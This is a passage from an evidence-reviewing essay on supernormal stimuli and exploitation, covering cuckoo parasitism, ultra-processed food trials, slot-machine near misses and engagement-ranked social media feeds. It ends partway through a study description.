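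The hosts' own chicks don't beg this hard, and *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives part of the reason. A chick that takes more than its share takes it from siblings, who carry many of the same genes, so selection restrains its begging. A cuckoo chick has no relatives in the nest, so it lacks this restraint.

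### How strong can the signal get?

Even an exploiter with no stake in the receiver's welfare may do badly by exaggerating too much, because the exaggeration can reveal it as an exploiter. Holen and colleagues (2001) modeled this with game theory in *Parasites and supernormal manipulation*. Parasites choose how intense a signal to send, and hosts choose whether to accept it. A more intense signal can get more out of a host that accepts, but hosts could also use high intensity to identify parasites.

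The model has one stable outcome, in which hosts accept every signal and parasites use the intensity that suits them best. It is stable only if that intensity is below a threshold, which depends on how common parasitism is. When parasites are rare, a host that rejects intense signals mostly rejects its own young, so parasites can exaggerate freely. Once parasites are common enough, hosts that reject intense signals do better and spread, so the outcome is no longer stable.

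A separate Bayesian illustration, with made-up numbers, shows where such a threshold comes from. It is much simpler than Holen and colleagues' model, because the exploiters in it don't choose their signals. Suppose that a receiver gains 1 by responding to an honest sender, loses 4 by responding to an exploiter, and gets 0 by refusing. If the chance that the sender is an exploiter is $q$, responding is worth on average

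$$(1-q) - 4q = 1 - 5q,$$

so the receiver should respond as long as $q$ is below 20%.

Let 5% of senders be exploiters. Before looking at the signal, the receiver should respond. Now suppose the signal is strong, and that exploiters are $L$ times as likely as honest senders to give one this strong. Bayes' rule gives

$$q = \frac{0.05\,L}{0.05\,L + 0.95}.$$

If $L$ is 2, $q$ is about 10% and the receiver still responds. If $L$ is 10, $q$ is about 34% and the receiver refuses. The switch comes at $L = 4.75$. For any other share of exploiters $p$, it comes at $L = (1-p)/(4p)$, which falls quickly as exploiters become more common:

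| Share of exploiters | Value of $L$ above which the receiver refuses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 24.75 |
| 5% | 4.75 |
| 10% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 1 |

In this illustration, a strong signal suggests an exploiter only because honest senders rarely produce one so strong. If an exploiter signals exactly as honest senders do, $L$ is 1, and the receiver should keep responding until exploiters make up a fifth of all senders. The illustration also assumes that the receiver can weigh these chances, or that selection has shaped it to respond as if it could. People can weigh them to some extent, and they may leave a website that pushes them too openly.

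Reed warblers face a similar choice with real numbers. Their problem is a cuckoo egg that looks like their own, and Davies calculates what they gain from trying to remove it. An unparasitized nest has four warbler eggs. A pair that accepts everything raises four chicks' worth of eggs if there is no cuckoo and none if there is. A pair that tries to reject picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. If there is a cuckoo egg, those mistakes cost the pair the whole brood, and even a correct rejection breaks half an egg on average, which leaves 2.5. The pair's average is then 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. If there is no cuckoo egg, the pair throws out some of its own and averages about 3.6. With a share $p$ of nests parasitized, the two policies are equally good when

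$$4(1-p) = 3.6(1-p) + 1.75p,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 19%.

Cuckoos parasitized 22% of nests in Davies's study area in 1985 and 9% in 1986, compared with 6% across Britain as a whole. So accepting an egg was usually the better policy, and the warblers accepted 97% of good imitation eggs. When the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected 56% of the imitations. They could evidently reject these eggs, but usually did so only when they had other evidence of a cuckoo.

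Cuckoo eggs may also mildly exaggerate features of host eggs. Davies points out that herring gulls preferred a model egg slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own, and that cuckoo eggs tend to differ from host eggs in the same two ways. But cuckoos are bigger than their hosts, which could explain the size of their eggs, and nobody has shown that hosts prefer eggs with these differences.

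The harms and benefits of rejecting eggs don't explain every host's behavior. The dunnock, a small brown songbird, lays plain blue eggs, and British cuckoos lay pale brown, spotted eggs in its nests. Dunnocks accept them all, although cuckoos parasitize them about as often as they do species that have learned or evolved to reject foreign eggs. Davies considers two possible explanations for such hosts. They may be early in their contest with the parasite and not yet have evolved a defense, in which case the exploitation will not last. Or rejecting eggs may harm them more than it seems to.

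### A signal on the wrong host

An exploiter's signal may also depend on which receiver it evolved with. Tian and colleagues studied barn swallows in northeastern China, where cuckoos mainly use oriental reed warblers. Cuckoos had parasitized 62 of 373 warbler nests in the area, while an earlier search of 349 swallow nests found no cuckoos. The researchers put a speaker near each swallow nest and filmed the parents for an hour at a time, in silence or while playing recordings of swallow chicks or of cuckoo chicks raised by warblers. In 2023 they added the calls of a cuckoo raised by swallows.

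Swallow fathers fed their chicks less often during both types of cuckoo call than in silence or during swallow calls. Mothers did so only during the calls of warbler-raised cuckoos. The researchers had expected the cuckoo calls to make the swallows work harder.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, and all the calls of the swallow-raised cuckoo came from one chick, recorded on a cellphone. But loudness can't explain why the parents did less when they heard cuckoo calls than when they heard nothing.

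The experiment didn't vary the strength of the cuckoo calls, so its results aren't evidence that receivers refuse a signal that is too strong. Tian and colleagues suggest that the calls have adapted to common hosts and work less well on others. But some unfamiliar receivers do respond. In earlier experiments, cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, and the calls of a different parasite, the shiny cowbird, increased feeding by great tits, which don't host it. So an exploiter's success with one kind of receiver is weak evidence about whether it will succeed with another.

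### Traps that became honest signals

Animals exploited by a signal sometimes evolve to benefit from it. In 2005 Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez described how this may have happened in splitfins, small Mexican freshwater fish. Males of some species have a yellow band on the tail that looks like a damselfly larva when it quivers, and females respond by trying to feed. According to Fissette and colleagues, chasing tails made females less efficient at finding real prey, so they evolved to need a stronger stimulus before responding, and males evolved a more conspicuous band. Eventually females stopped treating the band as food but kept using it to choose mates. Because the band takes substantial resources to produce, it now gives them some indication of a male's quality.

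So resistance made the signal more extreme at first. A researcher couldn't tell whether a female was still being exploited just from seeing that she responded to a conspicuous band.

Fissette and colleagues studied another case in sea lampreys, eel-like fish that swim up rivers to spawn. Migrating lampreys find a suitable stream partly by the smell of larvae living there, which includes an attractive compound called 3kPZS. Mature males release the same compound from their gills. Other lamprey species have 3kPZS in their larval odor but don't seem to use it as a male pheromone, so male sea lampreys probably took over an attraction that already existed. Ripe females can now tell males from larvae by a second compound, PZS. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, males release much less, and ripe females lose interest in 3kPZS when it comes with at least as much PZS.

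To test whether females also make this distinction earlier, while they are still migrating, the researchers put electronic tags in migrating females, released them about 250 meters below a fork in a Michigan river, and pumped a different smell into each channel. The females showed no preference between synthetic mixtures in the proportions typical of males and of larvae, but only 31 of the 140 females in that test chose a channel, so it could have missed a modest preference. When the researchers used the natural odors instead, 51 females chose a channel, and they favored the one with the larval odor.

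Females use the ratio of the two compounds when looking for a mate but don't appear to use it during migration, when something else in the natural odors makes a difference. Females have made the males' signal reliable while keeping the response it first exploited.

This was possible because both sides gain, as Noble's model requires. A ripe female has at most a week to find a male before she dies, and the pheromone helps her find one. A warbler gains nothing from a cuckoo, so even an honest version of the cuckoo's call would not benefit the warbler.

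### Which side adapts faster?

Dawkins and Krebs argued in 1979 that selection for better trickery is often stronger than selection for better defense, which is a general reason to expect exploiters to be ahead of their victims. A cuckoo that fools no host leaves no offspring, but a fooled host may breed again, and most hosts never meet a cuckoo.

*Behavior out of control* (Hafer‐Hahmann, 2019) describes a laboratory attempt to breed tiny crustaceans called copepods that resist manipulation by the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus*. The tapeworm lives first in a copepod and then in a fish that eats the copepod. While the tapeworm is too young to infect a fish, it makes the copepod less active, which keeps the copepod out of sight. Later it makes the copepod more active and easier to catch. Hafer‐Hahmann infected copepods and measured how much they moved after a small jolt that simulated an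 attack, both before and after the tapeworm was ready for its next host. She then bred from the males whose behavior had changed least or most, and repeated this for three generations.

The two lines diverged, but neither differed reliably from an unselected control line in how much the parasite changed the animals' behavior. Much of the divergence was in how active the animals were even without a parasite. In a similar experiment that selected the tapeworms instead, manipulation changed within a few generations.

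The parasite therefore adapted faster, at least over this short period. Hafer‐Hahmann weakened selection on the copepods by choosing only the males by their response, and she thinks real resistance might evolve with more time. The tapeworm also acts from inside its host, while a cuckoo can influence its host only through sight and sound, and a host may find it easier to ignore a signal than to overcome an infection.

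Receivers that can adjust within a lifetime have a faster defense. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, Davies and colleagues found that cuckoos parasitized 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 but only 2 to 6% between 1995 and 1997. Over the same period, the warblers' rejection of badly matched model eggs fell from 75% of nests to 25%. Davies calculates that this was too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting to the lower risk. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* reports that hosts adjust after direct experience of a parasite.

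This flexibility helps only with decisions the bird can make. Reed warblers can learn what their own eggs look like and compare a strange egg with them, but they never reject a cuckoo chick. Arnon Lotem, an Israeli biologist, suggested in 1993 that learning to recognize chicks would be dangerous. The cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, so a bird that learned what its young look like from a first brood containing only a cuckoo would reject its own chicks in every later brood.

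## Do people respond to engineered stimuli in the same way?

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argues in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) that people live among supernormal stimuli they have created. Human drives for food, sex and territory developed when what satisfied them was scarce, and Barrett thinks candy, pornography and television now act on those drives much as giant dummy eggs act on birds. She also cites huge-eyed stuffed animals, speeches about menacing enemies, and atomic bombs. According to Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts*, she wants new regulation to limit such stimuli, particularly where they threaten public health.

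The list is too varied to accept or reject as a whole. A convincing example would meet four conditions: we know which natural cue is involved, the product exaggerates that cue, people respond more strongly to the product than to the natural thing, and responding leaves them worse off. Even the gull chicks' striped rod and the jewel beetles' bottles don't meet all four conditions.

Atomic bombs don't meet the first condition, since our ancestors had no smaller natural version to evolve a response to. Pornography is a better example. Grinde and Husselman (2022), in *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation*, call it supernormal because it tends to offer better sexual stimuli than a person is likely to encounter in real life. That is plausible, but they don't cite an experiment comparing how people respond to each. They also argue that a supernormal stimulus need not make anyone unhappy.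 Looking at paintings may improve someone's life even if it does nothing for survival or reproduction.

### Ultra-processed food

Food is the best-tested case. Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets, many breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, are industrial products that combine food extracts with additives and contain little whole food. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health. Each person ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. The researchers provided about twice as many calories as each person needed and told people to eat as much or as little as they wanted. The two menus offered similar amounts of sugar, fat, carbohydrate, fiber and salt.

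People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed one. The response weakened slightly over time, as the gull chicks' pecking did. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 26 calories each day, but in the second week people still ate 459 more calories a day than on the unprocessed diet.

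Participants did not report enjoying the ultra-processed meals more. Average pleasantness ratings differed by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance, and ratings of hunger, fullness and satisfaction were also similar. People might have wanted the food more without liking it more, but there are more ordinary explanations.

One is energy density, the number of calories in a gram of food. Hall and colleagues matched the two diets on this only by counting the drinks, in which they had dissolved fiber supplements. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 calories per gram and the unprocessed meals had 1.06. People took in roughly 3,000 calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and 2,500 on the unprocessed one, and what they ate and drank averaged 1.36 and 1.09 calories per gram. Dividing calories by density gives about 2.2 kilograms a day on the ultra-processed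 diet and 2.3 on the other. So people probably didn't eat a greater weight of food on the ultra-processed diet.

*Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, which reanalyzed the meals from this trial, reports that people are sensitive to calories in energy-rich meals, so they don't simply eat a fixed weight of food. But they evidently adjusted too little to cancel the difference between the diets.

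Eating speed may also explain some of the extra calories. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 7 grams and 17 calories a minute, perhaps because softer food takes less chewing. They may therefore have eaten more before they felt full. They may also have kept eating until they had enough protein. Protein supplied 14% of the calories in the ultra-processed diet and 15.6% in the other, and people ate almost exactly the same amount of it on both. Hall and colleagues calculate that a drive to eat enough protein could explain at most about half of the extra calories.

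The effect also disappeared on the one day a week that each person spent in a sealed chamber that measured how much energy they used. On those days they ate from a separate menu and consumed about 2,650 calories on the ultra-processed diet and 2,630 on the unprocessed one. Either the chamber changed how people ate or the choice of dishes mattered more than whether they were ultra-processed.

A second trial by the same group tried to separate the explanations. Hall (2024) describes four diets, each lasting a week, with the same proportions of fat, carbohydrate, protein, fiber, sugar and salt. They differed in energy density and in how many "hyperpalatable" foods they contained, meaning foods high in both fat and sugar, fat and salt, or carbohydrate and salt. In an interview with the nutrition writer Bonnie Liebman, Hall gave results from the first half of the participants:

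| Diet | Energy density | Hyperpalatable foods | Calories eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | Low | Few | Comparison diet |
| Ultra-processed | High | Many | About 1,000 more a day |
| Ultra-processed | High | Few | Still too many, perhaps fewer than with many hyperpalatable foods |
| Ultra-processed | Low | Few | No overeating |

The last diet still contained dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers, so additives don't seem to matter much for overeating. Energy density seems to cause most of the effect, and hyperpalatable foods may add to it. These figures come from halfway through the trial, and the full sample could change them. The trial finished in August 2025 with 66 participants, according to BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

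"Hyperpalatable" here refers to a food's ingredients, not how much people enjoy it. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* explains that researchers measure palatability either by ingredients or by people's responses, which include how pleasant they find a food and how much of it they eat. Using the amount eaten to explain overeating would be circular.

### Eating at home

*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) studied 55 hospital staff in England who lived at home instead of on a ward. All were overweight or obese, and before the trial they got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. The researchers delivered all their meals, snacks and drinks. Each person was to spend eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight weeks on a minimally processed one, with a four-week break in between.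 Both diets followed British guidelines for healthy eating, and people could again eat as much as they liked.

People lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. So an ultra-processed diet doesn't always cause weight gain, at least when it is healthier than what people ate before. But the difference between the diets was in the same direction as Hall's, and the ultra-processed diet was again more energy-dense.

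This trial gives more support to the idea that taste matters. People rated the flavors of the minimally processed diet lower, and all ten who dropped out during a diet were on that one. Participants also reported better control over their cravings after eating it. Unlike in the hospital trial, the ultra-processed food came in its branded packaging, often with health claims, which may have affected how much people ate.

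More recent trials have varied eating speed directly. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for 14 days each, one with textures that slow eating and one with textures that speed it up. People ate less on the slower diet, and the effect lasted. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* (2026) reports an 11-day trial in which slower textures also reduced intake, and people did not make up for it later. Nearly all the meals on both diets in this trial were ultra-processed, so processing can't account for the difference.

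Researchers have not found overeating in every trial. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes a trial by Preston and colleagues in which 43 young men ate each type of diet at home for three weeks. Their calorie intake did not differ reliably between the diets, but nobody objectively checked whether the men kept to them. In an earlier trial that Nestle (2024) describes, people ate 813 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, and the researchers attributed the difference to less chewing.

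So food meets most of the four conditions, but perhaps not in the way Barrett suggests. A gull that retrieves a giant egg is responding to an exaggerated signal to start, whereas much of the extra eating in these trials could come from a weakened signal to stop. According to *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing*, unnaturally strong sensory appeal was one of the early explanations for overeating, but the ratings in Hall's first trial did not confirm it. If the weakened signal to stop is the main problem, a company could sell more food without making it more tempting, and people who watched out for temptation would not notice anything unusual.

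A product may sell because it is cheap or convenient, without exploiting any cue. Hall and colleagues estimated that the ingredients for 2,000 calories a day of their ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week, compared with $151 for the unprocessed meals. The trials gave people free meals, so they didn't measure how much price and convenience affect what people normally eat.

### Near misses on slot machines

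A slot machine that shows cherry, cherry, lemon has produced a near miss, a loss that looks almost like a win. In a game of skill, near misses are useful. A basketball player whose shots are landing closer to the hoop is probably improving and should keep doing whatever changed. But a slot machine picks each result at random, so a near miss doesn't help predict the next spin. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, suggest that near misses may exploit ways of learning that evolved for situations where outcomes aren't random. That would make a near miss more like a sensory trap than a supernormal stimulus, because it copies a useful cue without exaggerating it.

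The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1953 that near misses keep people playing at no cost to the gambling machine's owner. In *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) cite an analysis of manufacturers' design documents, which found that machines can show near misses much more often than chance would.

The evidence that near misses keep people playing is weaker than their reputation suggests. In one of the most cited experiments, Kassinove and Schare had players see near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then stopped both wins and near misses and counted how many more spins people played. The 30% group averaged about 10, and the other groups averaged 6 and 7. But the numbers varied so much within each group that a few very persistent players could have produced the difference. When Ghezzi and colleagues ran three similar experiments,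 the frequency of near misses had an effect in only one, and the most effective rate was 66%.

Another well-known experiment, by Cote and colleagues, has a different problem. Its first phase included 12 near misses and 9 wins, and every win came right after a near miss, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin. Players who took near misses as encouragement were right, whereas in a casino a near miss doesn't make a win on the next spin more likely.

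Pisklak and colleagues tested this with 296 students. Each play cost 5 cents, and one play in five won 40 cents. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. Some students then saw near misses, while others saw "far misses", which had the same number of matching symbols but with the odd one first. Among the 178 students who kept playing after the wins stopped, the type of miss made no reliable difference to how long they continued. Two experiments with pigeons gave the same result.

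Unlike a casino game, this one was profitable for players before the wins stopped. They got back an average of 8 cents for every 5 they spent, so they had good reason to continue whatever the losses looked like. The test itself may also be insensitive. In another experiment, pigeons learned that a colored light meant food, and pecked at it, but seeing the light did not make them work for longer once the food stopped. If even a real signal of food has no effect in this kind of test, the test's failure to detect a near-miss effect is weak evidence that there isn't one. By the same reasoning, the earlier positive results from such tests deserve less trust.

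Other measures give more support to the effect. *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) reports a series of replications with people recruited online. After near misses, players said they were more motivated to continue, and they played faster and bet more on the next spin. Palmer also found that near misses felt more pleasant than other losses, although the 2009 study he was replicating found they felt worse. These results are compatible with those of Pisklak and colleagues, because someone can bet more on the next spin, and so could lose more money, without playing for longer overall.

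The older claim still appears in the literature despite criticism. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (2026) presents near misses on 30% of spins as the rate that makes people persist, and even explains why 15% is too few and 45% too many.

### Losses that sound like wins

Modern slot machines let a player bet on many lines at once. In an example from Barton and colleagues, someone bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, 75 in total, and gets 30 back. Researchers call this a "loss disguised as a win" because the player has lost 45 credits, but the machine plays the same sort of sounds and animations as for a win.

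Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 experiments and field studies, 11 of which covered these disguised losses. Players who experienced more of them tended to overestimate how much they were winning by more, apparently because of the sounds and visuals. Players also found these losses exciting, and problem gamblers had a stronger preference than other gamblers for games that included them. The evidence is better on what players believe than on how much money they go on to lose.

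Still, this is a clearer example of exploitation than the near miss. We know that the celebration normally indicates a win and that here it is false, and players draw the wrong conclusion even though they could check the correct number of credits. But the celebration works because it is the same as the one for a real win, not because it is exaggerated.

### Is "supernormal" the right word?

Some writers use the term "supernormal stimulus" so broadly that it explains very little. In *I Am a Fake Loop*, Hendlin (2018) applies it to advertising in general, which he describes as mimicry that hijacks human instincts. But an advertisement for cheaper car insurance might use no evolved cue and simply inform people of a lower price. If that is still called supernormal, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

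The term also comes from a theory that ethologists have mostly abandoned. Tinbergen and his contemporaries thought that simple cues set off inborn mechanisms, which produced fixed patterns of behavior. Few human responses look like that, and many depend on learning. For example, people have to learn that three cherries in a row on a slot machine mean a win before they want to see them.

Learning doesn't rule out the comparison, though, since Ghirlanda and Enquist found much the same pattern in animals' learned and inherited responses. Learning even lets an exploiter create the response it will use. A casino can teach players that a jingle means money and then play the jingle when they lose, whereas a cuckoo has to use a response that its host already has.

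Culture makes the comparison harder in other ways. People who have learned different cues will respond to different products, so a result from one country or generation may not apply to another. People also make many of these products for themselves and for people they care about. Someone who bakes a very sweet cake for a friend exaggerates a cue without exploiting anyone.

### What people can do that gulls can't

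Barrett is optimistic about self-control because humans have "a giant brain" that, she writes, lets them override their instincts once they recognize what is happening. *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* argues, however, that willpower also evolved to deal with the temptations our ancestors faced and may not work as well against stronger ones. Even people who resist successfully have to make an effort each time.

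The food trials don't settle this disagreement. Hall and colleagues told participants that the study was about how processed and unprocessed diets affect how much people eat, and they still ate 508 more calories a day on the processed diet. But nobody had asked them to limit how much they ate, and they weren't allowed to see their own weight. They also reported about the same hunger and fullness on both diets, so they would have had few cues to guide them if they had tried to eat less. Self-control depends on noticing when to use it, which is harder when a product weakens the signal to stop.

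People can also change the product, which a reed warbler cannot do to a cuckoo. Food labels and taxes are meant to do this indirectly, and some gambling rules do it directly. Barton and colleagues report that the Australian state of Queensland has banned the intentional design of near misses, and consider the ban justified. The later failures to replicate make it seem less certain that the ban would reduce gambling. There is firmer evidence for a rule that stops machines from presenting losses as wins, at least if the aim is for players to know whether they are winning.

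## What have engagement-optimized feeds been measured to do?

Queensland could ban the intentional design of near misses because people had designed them. A social media feed is harder to regulate this way because nobody has to work out in advance what will keep users looking. Software can find out by recording what users do and showing them more of whatever worked.

### How the loop works

Engagement optimization means choosing what to show people by predicting what will make them click, watch, reply or return. In outline, a platform repeats five steps:

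1. It logs what each user does with each post, such as opening it, liking it, replying to it or pausing over it.
2. A statistical model trained on these logs estimates how likely a given user is to take each of these actions on a new post.
3. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, which reflects how much the company values that action, and adds up the results to get a score.
4. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the user's feed.
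5. The user's reactions enter the log, and the platform retrains the model on them.

For a user $u$ and a post $i$, the score in step 3 is

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k\,P(\text{action } k \mid u, i).$$

According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

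The weights matter a lot. Here is a case with made-up weights and probabilities:

| Action | Weight | Friend's vacation photo | Insult aimed at the user's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 8% | 3% |
| Reply | 10 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Linger | 5 | 2% | 4% |
| Score | | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The insult ranks first, although the user is more likely to like the photo, because the company gives replies and lingering more weight than likes. If all three actions counted equally, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.105 to the insult's 0.10.

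For this calculation, the model needs only a correlation between some feature of a post and what users do next, with no reference to anger, loyalty or the wish for status. If people with a drive to defend their group reply more to insults, the model predicts a higher probability of a reply to insults. A cuckoo's hosts shape its begging call in much the same way, by bringing more food in response to some calls than to others.

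A ranking algorithm only chooses among existing posts, so it can't exaggerate a cue on its own. But people who write posts can see which ones do well and write more like them. Milli and colleagues raise this as a possible long-term effect that a comparison of two feeds on a single day would miss.

### Choosing what you don't want

The loop treats what people do as evidence of what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates how this can go wrong with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

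Suppose a platform shows items A and B to 1,000 people each. There are 300 people who open A, but only 100 would say on reflection that it was worth seeing. Another 200 open B, and 180 would say so.

| | Open it | Value it on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Item A | 30% | 10% |
| Item B | 20% | 18% |

Ranking by engagement puts A ahead of B, although B ranks higher on reflective value. Retraining doesn't fix this, because the log contains only opens, so more data just strengthens the model's preference for A. The platform would have to ask people which items they value. It could then score each item as the share who open it plus $\lambda$ times the share who value it, which would put B first for any $\lambda$ above 1.25.

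Kleinberg and colleagues extend the idea to a whole session. They model the user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". Each item appeals to system 1 with probability $p$, and if it does, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability $1-q$ after each one. Each item also takes time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere.

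On average, then, the user sees $1/(1-q)$ items that system 2 wants. After that, system 1 may keep the session going for another item with probability $p$, then for another, and so on, which adds $p/(1-p)$ items that system 2 doesn't want. The expected session length and the expected net benefit are

$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Both terms of $L$ count as engagement, but the second one lowers $U$. If $q$ is 0.9, $\bar v$ is 2 and $W$ is 1, making the items more appealing to system 1 has these effects:

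| $p$ | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 21.5 | −1.5 |

Someone in the last row would be better off not using the app. Because system 2 also decides whether to open it, the user quits. A company that tracked only session length would see it rise steadily until the user quit, a pattern Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

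Now suppose the company had kept $p$ at 0.5 and offered material that stayed worthwhile for 18 items on average. Sessions would also last 19 items, but the net benefit would be 17 instead of 1. So the same session length can come from a happy user or from one who is about to leave.

In this model, the company wants only to make users happy but fails because it misreads their behavior, so changing its incentives would not be enough. The two systems resemble wanting and liking, though system 2's preferences are judgments, not pleasures. It is an assumption that those judgments are what the person really wants, and people may say in a survey that they want serious news partly because it sounds better. The model also gives no estimate of $p$ for any real feed.

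### Do people want what the algorithm shows them?

Milli and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of ranking differ. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets shows what the algorithm adds beyond people's choices of whom to follow. This distinction matters because researchers studying YouTube's supposed "rabbit holes" found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere.

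The clearest difference was in anger. Tweets chosen by the algorithm were angrier than chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets. A standard deviation measures how much ratings normally vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each.

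When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, people rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed's, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. This fits the case of items A and B, at least for politics. For other tweets, the algorithm was slightly better than the chronological feed at showing people what they said they wanted.

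Ranking by what people say they want also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by choosing the ten tweets that each person had rated most worth seeing. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility toward the reader's own side but about as much toward the other side. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, which may have included few civil ones from opponents. Still, this suggests that people's preference for their own political group is partly deliberate, so a feed that caters to it isn't necessarily exploiting an impulse.

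### Time spent

Feed algorithms hold people's attention. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Users with the chronological feed were less active on the platforms and spent substantially less time on them.

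The effect on X (formerly Twitter) seems to be smaller. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among those who had previously used the algorithmic feed, switching it off lowered the index by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

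*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these trials. A browser extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, from shortly before the 2024 US election until after the inauguration. Each person got the normal feeds or one of five alternatives, with changes such as moving compassionate posts up, moving outrage down or adding news from reliable outlets. If the platforms' own rankings already kept people on for as long as possible, any change should have reduced the time they spent. Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X.

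A few seconds matter little, but the increase on X counts against a strong version of premise 4, that a system able to test and adjust its signals will find the ones that work. Outsiders increased use of X by rearranging and adding posts, though they weren't trying to increase it. However, X may have been optimizing for something other than time, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so some people may have moved their browsing there from their phones.

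These experiments compare one feed with another, so they don't show how much of their use people would rather avoid. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment that looked for two signs of unwanted use, habit and lack of self-control, in about 2,000 American adults. It covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants got a temporary reward for using social media less, and they kept using it less after the reward ended, which suggests a habit. Some participants got a tool for limiting their own future screen time, and it reduced their use substantially. This suggests a lack of self-control, because people who always used their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to set a limit.

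Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. *Digital addiction*, a 2026 policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, gives the figure as about one-third. The estimate is large but depends on the model's assumptions. It also doesn't show how much ranking contributes, because people can overuse a web browser that ranks nothing. Participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how using social media now would form a habit, so many people who would benefit from a limit might not think to set one.

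### Mood and well-being

In Milli and colleagues' survey, tweets chosen by the algorithm made people 0.27 standard deviations angrier than tweets from the chronological feed did. They also made people slightly sadder, more anxious and happier, by 0.09 to 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers had expected less anger, sadness and anxiety, reasoning that a company testing what brings people back would end up making them feel good. That was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data didn't support.

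In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 election. They used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. After three days with the normal feed, some participants had these posts moved far down their feeds for a week, while others saw extra ones. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

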